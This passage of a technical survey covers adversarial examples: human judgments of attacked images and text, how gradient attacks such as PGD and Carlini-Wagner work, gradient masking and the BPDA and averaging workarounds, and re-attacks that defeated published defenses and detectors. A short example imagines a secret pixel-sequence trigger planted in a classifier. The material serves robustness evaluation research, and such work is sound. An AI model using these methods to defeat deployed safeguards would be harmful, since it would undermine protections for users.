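The ℓ∞ budgets in the digit study are about ten times the 8/255 that is common for color photographs, so the study's rates do not apply to photographs altered within that smaller budget. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) also deals with large changes after which a model still confidently gives its original answer, and notes that researchers have not yet measured how people respond to such images.

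### The human ceiling on attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied the usual budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, whose test set has 10,000 small photographs in ten classes. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71% against AutoAttack, the set of attacks used for a public leaderboard, so it misclassified 2,629 altered images. Three members of the research team labeled these images and then the unaltered versions, over several days and at their own pace. GPT-4, then a leading AI model, labeled the altered images as a fourth rater.

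The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the altered images, or 1,675 on average. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that did not fool the model, their accuracy on the whole set would be

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 ≈ 90.5%

This suggests the highest meaningful score on the test is around 90%. To score 100%, a model would have to give the original label even where people see something else, which is the error Tramèr and colleagues describe.

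Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one rater with high confidence, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the model and most of the raters chose the same wrong class, and the rest showed no clear object. Without the invalid images, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.46%.

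The 90% ceiling is a rough estimate. The three people scored about 25% lower on the altered images than on the unaltered ones, which implies they scored 85% to 89% on the unaltered ones, depending on whether the 25% is relative or in percentage points. They would therefore have missed some of these images without any attack, enough to account for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points they lost. But they did not see the remaining 7,371 images, and any mistakes on those would lower the estimate.

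The researchers also estimated a ceiling without human raters. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted a formula for the loss under attack. With training images of ideal quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where N is the number of parameters in the network and D the number of training images. As both grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches E, which the fit put at 0.48. The researchers converted loss to accuracy with a straight line, which gives 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 ≈ 0.90. This matches the human estimate closely, but some of that is probably luck. A second formula in the same paper has E = 0.52, which the same line converts to about 87%. Both figures also extrapolate far beyond any network the researchers trained.

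*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) also disputes the assumption that changes within 8/255 never alter the class people see. It argues that some apparently successful attacks changed the features that both people and models use.

Where no customary budget exists, testers can use human ratings to set one. *StyleAT* (2026), a study of attacks that edit faces, asked 181 people whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. They were right on about 85% of unaltered same-person pairs. When one photograph was altered, accuracy for two attacks fell to 65% and 70% at low budgets, and to 33% and 47% at the highest budgets. The researchers cited this drop as their reason for not going higher. But people usually failed to recognize the person at the highest budgets, so a model's failure there does not show that it is worse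 than people.

### Altered text

Text has no equivalent of an invisible change to a pixel, so many attacks replace words with synonyms and use software to reject replacements that seem too different. Morris and colleagues tested two such attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, on film and business reviews. For each combination of attack and dataset, ten crowd workers rated each of 100 successful examples on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below 4 ("agree").

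The researchers then tightened TextFooler's similarity thresholds until raters agreed on average that the meaning survived, and added a grammar checker. The attack's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on short film reviews and from 93.2% to 5.3% on business reviews. Most of the original successes therefore depended on loose synonyms. The stricter rules may also exclude some valid rewordings, so the low rates do not prove that the classifier is robust.

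Loose rules about allowed changes had also distorted comparisons between attacks. In its original paper, TextFooler had a higher success rate than GeneticAttack. But when Morris and colleagues applied the same strict rules to both search methods, GeneticAttack's succeeded slightly more often (12.0% against 10.6%).

In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 participants to label over 3,000 short reviews, some original and some altered by one of nine attacks. The participants' labels differed from the original labels for 28.14% of the altered reviews and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for only about 17 percentage points of the disagreement on altered reviews.

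The estimated share of reviews that lost their original sentiment depends on what the attacks did to them. The results would fit attacks that reversed the sentiment of about 22% of the reviews and left the rest alone, or attacks that garbled about 44% so badly that people had to guess.

For two of the attacks, BAE and CLARE, people gave the altered text its original label only 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between positive and negative. For IGA, the attack that best preserved the label, the figure was 87.5%, about the same as for unaltered text. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether people gave the original label, so limiting that number does not ensure that they will.

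People gave TextFooler's altered texts the same label as the originals 85.9% of the time. This is compatible with the doubts of Morris and colleagues' raters about whether the meaning was preserved, because readers can often tell that a review is hostile even when its details have changed. The label matters more than the details when testing sentiment classifiers.

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark built by applying 14 attack methods to five language tasks, reports that around 90% of the generated examples change the meaning or mislead people. That figure is easy to misread because it includes examples removed by automatic filters. Of every 100 sentiment examples made by changing words, the filters removed about 62 that did not also fool other models and another 16 in which too many words had changed. People rejected about 12 of the remaining 22, leaving 10.

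Only the human rejections measure label validity, because an example that fails to fool a second model may still be valid. An example passed only if at least four of five raters agreed and the majority's label matched the original. Across the five tasks, people rejected between 53% and 71% of the word-level examples they saw. Between 18% and 31% failed because the majority chose a new label, and the other rejected examples failed because raters disagreed.

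Even these rates probably exaggerate the problem. Keeping only the examples that fool several models favors those with wrong labels, as in other tests built from items that models failed. The agreement rule would also reject some unaltered text. On MNLI, the task of judging how two sentences relate, individual raters were right about 80% of the time on ordinary items. If their errors were independent, about a quarter of those items would fail the rule.

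An alteration can be obvious and still leave the label intact. On the sentiment task, people rejected about 22% of the examples they saw from TextBugger, which adds typos such as "bybble" for "bubble", compared with 63% of TextFooler's. Whether an alteration also has to look natural depends on the threat model. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' study thought a computer had altered 60% of the altered reviews and 21% of the originals. Such suspicion would matter to someone writing phishing emails, but Morris and colleagues point out that people who download a pirated document do not care that someone altered it to get past a filter. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), another human evaluation of text attacks, found that their output often read unnaturally and did not properly preserve the label.

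### Raters, time limits and instructions

The wording of the question put to raters can change the result. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced GeneticAttack, reported that people classified the attack's examples correctly and found them similar to the originals. Morris and colleagues had raters score the same attack on preserving meaning, and it received a low 2.70. Morris and colleagues point out that people tend to call two sentences "similar" when most of the words match, even if the meanings differ.

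*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) asked people to spot altered images, and the instructions affected the results. In one test, half of 50 images were altered, and people flagged 42% of those altered by the paper's own method. In a second test, all 40 images were altered, by four different methods, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to pick 20. People flagged only about 30% of the images altered by the paper's method at the same budget, because they used up their picks on more conspicuous attacks. Neither figure measures whether people could still recognize what was in the pictures.

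Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which adversarial images made with ordinary networks fooled people only when they had little time to look. But people may misclassify images made by attacking robust networks however long they look. The human ceiling may therefore fall as models become more robust, because attacks on them produce more images that also mislead people.

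The choice of raters limits how far the results generalize. Bartoldson and colleagues' three raters already knew CIFAR-10 and had to choose one of its ten classes, so some of their correct answers were guesses. Answers from three colleagues also cannot show how much people in general vary, and the team has put some of the images online as a quiz to collect more. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' larger sample, English proficiency did not affect the labels people chose, but the texts were all English reviews of at most 50 words.

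The human and model scores on attacked photographs also measure different things. The raters saw images that AutoAttack had found by searching for ways to fool the model. Nobody ran a similar search against the raters, so their 90% score does not estimate human robust accuracy. Such a search would be difficult to run on people because it can take so many queries. Under Morris and colleagues' strict rules, for example, GeneticAttack's search method averaged over 4,000 queries per review.

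## How optimized attacks work and why they can fail unnoticed

An optimized attack searches for an adversarial example by changing the image to increase a loss function the attacker has chosen. With white-box access, the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss for every pixel at once through backpropagation, the procedure developers use to train networks. The gradient gives the direction in which to change each pixel's value. If the gradient is wrong or missing, the attack can fail even when the model is easy to fool.

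### From one step to many

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the simplest version, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x),y)\big)$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by the full budget, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. This is the attack worked through earlier for a linear classifier, where no permitted perturbation raises the loss more. On a deep network, it works only if the loss keeps rising roughly linearly from the original image to the edge of the budget.

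That was often close enough to true for undefended networks. One step raised the error rate of a network on CIFAR-10 to 87%. A single step worked much less well for harder goals. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) tried to make an ImageNet classifier give a randomly chosen wrong answer. The single-step method succeeded 2% of the time, even though it could use any budget, while a version that took many small steps succeeded 99% of the time.

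It is also easy to defend against single-step attacks without making a model robust. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that networks trained on single-step examples with a large budget learned to recognize those examples and had no robustness to attacks with more steps. The gradient at the original image can point in a useless direction even when the gradient a short distance away points in a better one. Carlini and colleagues note that the fast gradient sign method was a demonstration that networks behave almost linearly, and advise against testing with it alone.

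Projected gradient descent (PGD) recomputes the gradient after every small step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{t}),y)\big)\Big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which brings the image back within the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection just clips each pixel value to stay within the budget of its original value. If a pixel started at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and the budget is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step that takes it to 110 ends at 108. The attacker also clips each value to the valid range for an image.

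An attack's step size and number of steps have to suit its budget. Seven steps of size 1 cannot reach the edge of a budget of 8, while steps that are too large jump back and forth across the best point. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against attacks with a budget of 8 that took seven steps of size 2, enough to move 14 in total. They then tested it with 20 steps of the same size.

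They started each search at a random point within the budget, because the original image may lie where the gradient is small or misleading. A tester can repeat the search from several starting points and count the image as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits, trained to resist PGD, had an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under the single-step fast gradient sign method. Accuracy fell to 93.2% with 40 steps of PGD from one starting point, 90.4% with 20 starting points, and 89.3% with 100 steps from each of the 20. The strongest attack lowered accuracy by 9.5 points, about three times as much as the single-step method.

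To see whether more searching would find much higher losses, the researchers restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of a few images. The searches ended at many different points, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD, although they acknowledged that isolated points with far higher loss might exist. PGD is still the usual starting point, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) calls it "arguably the most widely used" attack of its kind.

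### The Carlini-Wagner attack

PGD looks for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner's attack, published a year earlier, looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer t. It also corrects a weakness in the loss function that PGD normally uses. The ℓ2 version minimizes

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

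where δ is the perturbation and Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i, the raw score that the network later converts into a probability. (The f in this formula is a loss, not the model.) The difference inside it is positive as long as some other class scores higher than t, and it reaches zero when t catches up. The constant κ sets how far ahead t must get before the attack stops pushing. It is normally zero, and higher values give adversarial examples that are more likely to work on other models.

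The constant c sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and causing a wrong answer. If c is too low, the attack barely changes the image and fails, and if it is too high, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. They also write each altered pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and adjust w instead of the pixel, which keeps every pixel in the valid range of 0 to 1 without clipping.

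They chose the loss by comparing seven candidates on handwritten digits. Two differed only in that one compared probabilities and the other compared logits. With randomly chosen target classes, the probability version succeeded 44% of the time and the logit version succeeded every time. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the most common choice in earlier attacks, also always succeeded, but its perturbations were about 25% larger than those of the best loss.

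Probabilities are a problem for the attack because they barely change when a network is confident. Around an unaltered image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss averaged about 2⁻²⁰, compared with 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large near the adversarial example, and the attack no longer keeps the perturbation small. Differences between logits change at a much steadier rate, so one value of c can work throughout the search.

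When a model is extremely confident, the gradient disappears. Suppose the correct class has a logit 5 higher than a rival's. The rival's probability is then e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.007 times that of the correct class, which is small but usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 shrinks this ratio to e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer records the rival's probability as zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Defensive distillation, an early defense, enlarged the logits in this way, and an attack that compared logits directly defeated it.

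The Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares logits, can produce a weaker attack than cross-entropy. On Mądry and colleagues' digit network, 40 steps of PGD left accuracy at 94.0% with the Carlini-Wagner loss and 93.2% with cross-entropy. A tester needs to try both, because the better one depends on how the model was built and trained.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

The zero gradient of an overconfident network is a case of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three forms of masking that arise from a defense's design. It also describes the ways around them that let the researchers defeat most of the defenses they examined.

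Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect. A defense can cause them by using an operation with no useful derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression, or through numerical errors. Stochastic gradients come from a defense that randomly changes the image or the network each time it runs, so a gradient computed for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing and exploding gradients occur when a defense passes its output back into itself many times, because the overall gradient is the product of the slopes at every stage. A slope of one half at each of 200 stages gives about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero. A slope of 2 at each stage gives about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too large to store in 32 bits.

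Developers can make this mistake in good faith. They often add such a component for other reasons and then find that PGD no longer works, which is also what they would see if the model had become robust.

### A classifier that rounds its inputs

The linear classifier from earlier shows how convincing the illusion can be. It has 3,072 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, and it gives a cat picture a score of 0.5. With a budget of 8/255, the fast gradient sign method lowers that score by about 0.96, so the classifier answers "dog".

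Now suppose the developer rounds every input to the nearest 1/16 before classification, and the rounded cat picture still scores 0.5. The graph of the rounding function is a staircase, flat except at the jumps, where the slope is undefined, so the gradient of the score is zero for almost every image. The sign of zero is also zero, so the fast gradient sign method and PGD both return the picture unchanged, whatever the budget or number of steps. A random start does not help much, because it typically shifts the score by only about 0.017 and PGD then stays where it landed. In this test, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, so the model looks perfectly robust.

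The attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when running the classifier but ignoring it when computing the gradient. A rounded value is close to the original, so the attacker treats the rounding step as if it returned its input unchanged, which gives the step a slope of 1. The gradient of the score is then the weights, as before, and the attacker moves each input by 8/255 against the sign of its weight.

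Many of these moves have no effect, because the input rounds to the same value as before. The steps of the staircase are 1/16 = 0.0625 wide and the attacker moves each input by about 0.0314. If the pixel values are evenly spread, an input therefore crosses a jump with a probability of about 0.502. When it does, its rounded value changes by a full 1/16, twice as much as the attacker moved it. On average, the two effects cancel:

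3,072 × 0.01 × 0.502 × 1/16 ≈ 0.96

The expected shift is the same as without rounding. Its standard deviation is only about 0.017, so the score almost certainly ends up near −0.46 and the classifier outputs "dog". Adversarial examples therefore still exist even though rounding removed the gradient.

The assumption about pixel values matters. If every value were exactly a multiple of 1/16, the nearest jump would be 1/32 = 0.03125 away. A budget of 7/255 could not reach it, so the rounding would be a real defense, but a budget of 8/255 would reach every jump and shift the score by 1.92. Real photographs, however, have values spread between the steps.

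Athalye and colleagues call this remedy backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). In its general form, the attacker uses the real component in the forward pass, which computes the model's answer, and replaces any troublesome component with a similar smooth function in the backward pass, which computes the gradient. They found that using the substitute in both passes worked far less well or not at all, because the attack then targeted a different model. BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD because each gradient is slightly wrong.

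BPDA can also bypass a long loop that makes gradients vanish or explode. If a defense uses such a loop to move each image to a nearby "natural" one, the attacker can instead change variables to search only among images that the defense would leave alone, and compute gradients through the classifier without going through the loop.

### Averaging over randomness

When a defense uses randomness, the attacker looks for an image that the model gets wrong on average over the random draws. At each step, the attacker runs the defense several times, computes a gradient for each run, and changes the image in the direction of the average gradient. This method, called expectation over transformation, works because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients.

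Suppose a defense hardly affects the linear classifier's score but adds normally distributed noise to the gradient at each input, with a standard deviation of 0.1, ten times the size of a weight. With one run, the attacker gets the right sign for only about 54% of the inputs. Most of the moves cancel, so a single step with the full budget lowers the score by about 0.08, far less than the margin of 0.5. Averaging 100 runs reduces the noise by a factor of √100 = 10. The attacker then gets about 84% of the signs right, the score falls by about 0.66, and the attack succeeds.

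The number of runs needed depends on the defense. Athalye and colleagues got useful gradients from ten runs per step against a defense that randomly switched off parts of the network. A later attack on a model with a very irregular loss averaged over 2,000 random points.

Some recent defenses combine all of these difficulties. In diffusion purification, a generative model adds noise to an image and then removes it over dozens of steps, to try to remove the perturbation too. The process is random and very deep, and computing its full gradient takes a lot of memory. *ADBM* (2024) describes repeated attempts to test one such defense, DiffPure. DiffPure's makers approximated the gradient with a method that others found to be flawed. A second team used a better approximation, and a third computed the full gradient but used too few steps or random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of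 Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) combined exact gradients with averaging and found that DiffPure and a similar defense did worse than their makers had claimed.

### Checks on the attack

Carlini and colleagues list checks that can help a tester detect a masked gradient. Most of them compare two attacks, one of which should be at least as strong as the other.

An attack should succeed at least as often when its budget increases, because every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. If it succeeds less often at the larger budget, it has missed adversarial examples. A very large budget must reduce accuracy to the level of guessing, since the attacker could replace the whole image. The researchers recommend plotting accuracy against the budget until the curve reaches that level. On CIFAR-10, changes of 0.2 on the 0-to-1 scale already make most images unrecognizable, so high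 accuracy at that budget is a sign of a broken attack.

Iterated attacks should beat single-step ones because they can correct their direction along the way. If they do worse, the search may be stuck or the steps may be too large. Plotting the loss at each step helps find the cause, since the loss should mostly rise.

White-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, because an attacker with full access can ignore the extra information. A black-box attacker may query the model to estimate which changes help, or may build adversarial examples on a similar model and try them on the target. Neither approach needs the target's gradient, so success where PGD failed suggests gradient masking. One 2018 defense scored 80% against its makers' white-box attack but 67% on adversarial examples made with another model. Carlini and colleagues advise comparing the attacks image by image, because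 averages can hide cases in which only the weaker attack succeeds. They also warn that query-based black-box attacks tend to fail against defenses that use randomness, so the comparison is of little use for those defenses.

An attack should run for enough steps that adding more doesn't change the result. If doubling the number of steps produces more successes, the search had not finished. With a perturbation limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, white-box attacks usually need 100 to 1,000 steps, although an attack on one defense needed a million. Hardly any real attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000, so a low limit on steps is difficult to justify.

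Finally, the attack must work on a model known to be weak. If it fails there, its failure on the defended model is not evidence that the defense works. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) turns this into a standard test by modifying the defended model so that every test image has at least one adversarial example. An attack passes if it finds one for at least 95% of the images. The original attack on one published defense found one for 4%. In another case, correcting how the attack handled some layers and raising the number of steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 100%.

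These checks differ in what they can detect, as the table shows for the rounded classifier. The attack uses the true gradient, which is zero, and starts from the original image.

| Check | Result on the rounded classifier | Does it expose the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A larger budget helps | No successes at any budget | Yes |
| A very large budget reduces accuracy to chance | Accuracy stays at its clean level | Yes |
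| Iterated attacks beat single-step ones | Both leave the image unchanged | Only if the tester questions the tie |
| White-box attacks beat black-box ones | Examples made on the unrounded classifier succeed | Yes |
| More iterations change nothing | Nothing changes | No |
| The attack works on a weak model | It succeeds if the weak model has no rounding and fails if it has | Only if the weak model keeps the rounding |

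The check on iterations is the easiest to misread, because the result is also stable when the search never starts. Random sampling, which Carlini and colleagues also suggest, would not expose the problem either. If a gradient attack works, random sampling should find nothing that the attack missed. Here it also finds nothing, but the reason is that random changes almost never add up to a shift of 0.5.

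A robust model can also fail a check. Mądry and colleagues' digit network lost another 1.4 points of accuracy when they increased PGD from 40 steps to 100. The shorter search had not finished, but most of the network's robustness was real. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient and tell readers not to follow it mechanically.

Recent papers routinely report such checks, but the results still need careful interpretation. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) tests a random defense and finds that accuracy keeps falling as PGD takes more steps. The paper treats this as a good sign because the attack has not stalled, but it also means that the search has not finished and the reported accuracy is too high. The paper cites as a second good sign that a black-box attack left an accuracy of 81.81%, while a stronger white-box suite left 76.63%.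 That order is expected, but it is weak evidence when the defense is random, because randomness also hampers black-box attacks. The paper concedes that stronger adaptive attacks might lower its figures.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of a quantum machine-learning model, requires four checks before any claim of robustness. All 50 of its test rows passed. One of the checks could hardly have failed, because it requires the loss to rise with the budget on a curve that carries over the best result from every smaller budget. The paper reports that the separate searches behind that curve broke the rule in 5 of 40 cases. The full model's accuracy fell from 72.5% to 6.5% at the largest budget in the main test. This is consistent with passing the checks, because they test whether the attack works, and a working attack lowers a weak model's accuracy.

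### Indicators of attack failure

Most of the checks compare the final results of two attacks. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) instead examined the workings of a single attack and wrote software to detect six ways it can go wrong.

| Failure | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss varies by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within 0.001 of the image | Average over randomness |
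| Software error | The search finds an adversarial example but returns a later point that fails | Return the best point found |
| Unfinished search | The best loss improves by at least 1% of its total range in the last ten steps | Take more steps or change their size |
| Attack on the wrong model | The result fools a stand-in but not the defended model | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss function |

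The researchers were the first to describe the software error and the dead end. The error was that the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the model. In two of the tests they re-examined, this hid adversarial examples for 23% and 33% of the images. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient attacks, also found library errors that stopped some attacks from running properly.

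Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. With the original attacks, robust accuracy on 100 test images ranged from 32% to 95% and averaged 67%. Every defense triggered at least one indicator. After the researchers applied the matching remedies, robust accuracy ranged from 0% to 9% and averaged 2%. The indicators gave no warnings for two other models that the researchers had tested properly from the start. Robust accuracy was 0% for the undefended model and 48% for the one trained on adversarial examples.

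The researchers already knew that most of the original tests were flawed, so this shows that the indicators detect familiar mistakes, but not how well they would detect unfamiliar ones. Some of the budgets were also very large. For models of handwritten digits, the limit was 0.5, enough for an attacker to turn any image gray, so a high score was suspicious even without an indicator.

The study also shows that an attack's success can depend heavily on its loss function. The researchers ran a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss based on differences between logits. The distilled network's accuracy was 99% with cross-entropy and 0% with the logit loss. For a defense that tries to detect attacks, accuracy was 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with the logit loss. A tester who used only one of these losses would have greatly overestimated the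 robustness of one of the two models.

Pintor and colleagues examined six more published models, and all six triggered the warning for a dead end. An attack with no limit on how much it could change an image still failed on two to five of ten images for five of the models, and on all ten for the sixth. A working attack would have succeeded on every image, because it could have replaced each one with a different picture. The researchers called the evaluations unreliable, but they did not go on to find attacks that lowered the scores. The warning shows that the tests were incomplete, but the models' true robustness within the normal budget remains unknown.

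In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) asked whether the path of an attack can also reveal how robust a model is. Durgule recorded all 20 steps of PGD on 3,000 images of clothing for each of three small networks. One had ordinary training, and the other two had trained on adversarial examples with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, ending at average losses of 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2 was 8% and 68%. Durgule concluded that similar loss curves can hide large differences in robustness.

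However, the comparison mixes two budgets. Durgule recorded the loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks' robust accuracy was also similar, at 73% and 75%. The curves were therefore a fair guide to robustness at that budget, and the large difference appeared only at the other budget, which they did not cover. The study's results on gradient direction are more informative. At the start of the attack, successive gradients pointed in much the same direction for one network (average similarity 0.76, where 1 means identical) and in quite different directions for the other (0.20), although the two were about equally robust at that budget. An erratic gradient is therefore a reason to examine the attack more closely, but it does not show that a model only appears robust. The results come from one small network design and one set of images.

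### Why passing every check proves nothing

An attack that works properly should pass these checks, but an ineffective one can pass them too. The checks compare attacks with one another or look for known faults, so they can all miss a weakness in the model that none of the attacks can find.

Suppose a model classifies half of all images correctly under a well-designed PGD attack. Someone then adds a rule to its code that makes it give a wrong answer whenever the first 100 pixel values, on the 0-to-255 scale, form a secret sequence of odd and even numbers. An ordinary image has about an 8 × 10⁻³¹ probability of matching the sequence by chance, so the rule never affects a normal test. But an attacker who knows the sequence can make any image match it by changing each of those values by at most 1, so the model's true robust accuracy is now zero.

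The checks would reveal nothing wrong. PGD would still succeed more often with larger budgets, beat single-step and black-box attacks, give stable results after enough steps and defeat weak models. The measured accuracy would stay at 50%, because the gradient doesn't reflect the rule and random sampling would never find the sequence. Anyone who read the code would see the rule immediately. Someone would have to add such a rule deliberately, but Mądry and colleagues could not rule out isolated points of high loss in ordinary networks.

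Comparing an attack with the best known result has the same limitation. AttackBench scores each attack by how close its perturbations come to the smallest that any of the tested attacks found, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) recommends choosing a reliable attack by these scores. The scores can expose an attack that is weaker than the others, but the smallest known perturbation is only an upper bound on the smallest one that would fool the model. The test with guaranteed adversarial examples can mislead too, because some of the weak evaluations in that study passed it.

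*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on robustness testing, lists gradient masking as a still-evolving problem and finds that no single procedure covers all of fixed defenses, random defenses, models that handle several kinds of data, and agents. Pintor and colleagues compare their indicators to software tests, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none. Carlini and colleagues recommend that other researchers attack a defense again even if its makers followed all of the advice Carlini and colleagues give. In 2019, they estimated that only one paper re-examined existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones.

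## Published defenses attacked a second time

Most of what researchers know about inflated robustness scores comes from attacking published defenses again. Independent researchers keep the defense and its stated threat model but look for a stronger attack, since rerunning the original one would usually just reproduce the original score. A successful attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the defended model on the altered inputs and see whether its answers are wrong.

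An attack refutes the original claim only if it stays within the stated threat model, and attackers can exceed it by mistake. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-tested a defense that combines a network's internal representations of an image at several noisy resolutions. A bug in an earlier version of the paper produced perturbations ten times larger than the defense's limit, so those results did not test the claim. The corrected attack still lowered robust accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes.

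### Ten detectors

Some defenses try to detect adversarial examples so that the system can reject them, instead of trying to classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors, taken from the first seven papers to propose them, and bypassed all ten.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the detectors against an attacker who does not know that a detector exists and runs their 2016 attack on the classifier. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their makers believed, even under this easy test. One of them, a small network attached to an inner layer of the classifier, detected 99% of the adversarial examples made with simple methods such as the fast gradient sign method. Against the stronger 2016 attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train detected 81%, and it also flagged 28% of ordinary images.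 If one image in 100 were adversarial, fewer than 3% of the images it flagged would be adversarial.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool it and the classifier at the same time. Carlini and Wagner merged the two into one function with an extra class for "adversarial":

$$G(x)_i = Z_F(x)_i \;\text{ for } i\le N, \qquad G(x)_{N+1} = \big(Z_D(x)+1\big)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here Z_F gives the classifier's logits for the N ordinary classes, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when it flags an image. A positive Z_D gives the extra class the highest score, provided the top ordinary logit is above zero. So an image that G assigns to a wrong ordinary class has fooled both the classifier and the detector. Attacking G defeated the inner-layer detector completely. The average perturbation had to be 34% larger than without the detector, but the altered images still looked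 identical to the originals.

Another detector used principal component analysis to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary ones. This method describes each image as a sum of patterns, ordered from those that vary most across the dataset to those that vary least. On MNIST, adversarial digits contained much more of the last patterns than ordinary digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this difference to the pixels at the image border, which are nearly always exactly zero in ordinary MNIST digits but slightly positive after an attack. The difference vanished on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. Even on MNIST, an attack that did not change the last patterns went undetected.

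The detector that held up best runs the network many times, each time switching off random neurons, and flags an image if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on it failed, with the detector still catching 60% of the adversarial examples. They found that the measure of disagreement used probabilities, which cause the problem their 2016 loss avoids by comparing logits. Their new loss averaged over several fixed random versions of the network, and this second attack succeeded 98% of the time, so they would have overestimated the detector if they had stopped after the first attempt. On CIFAR-10, the second attack needed perturbations about five times larger, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was not "completely broken".

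### The 2018 conference defenses and adversarial training

Athalye and colleagues examined all nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without proving it. Seven of the nine defenses relied on gradient masking. The researchers defeated six of these completely and the seventh partly, each within its own threat model.

The other two used adversarial training, in which a developer trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. In the version developed by Mądry and colleagues, the aim is to find the network weights θ that solve

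$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,\mathcal{D}(x,x')\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

The part in brackets is the worst-case loss from the first definition of robustness. The developer approximates it with PGD. For each batch of training images, the developer attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights to reduce the loss on the altered images. If the attack misses most adversarial examples, the network learns to resist only the few that the attack finds.

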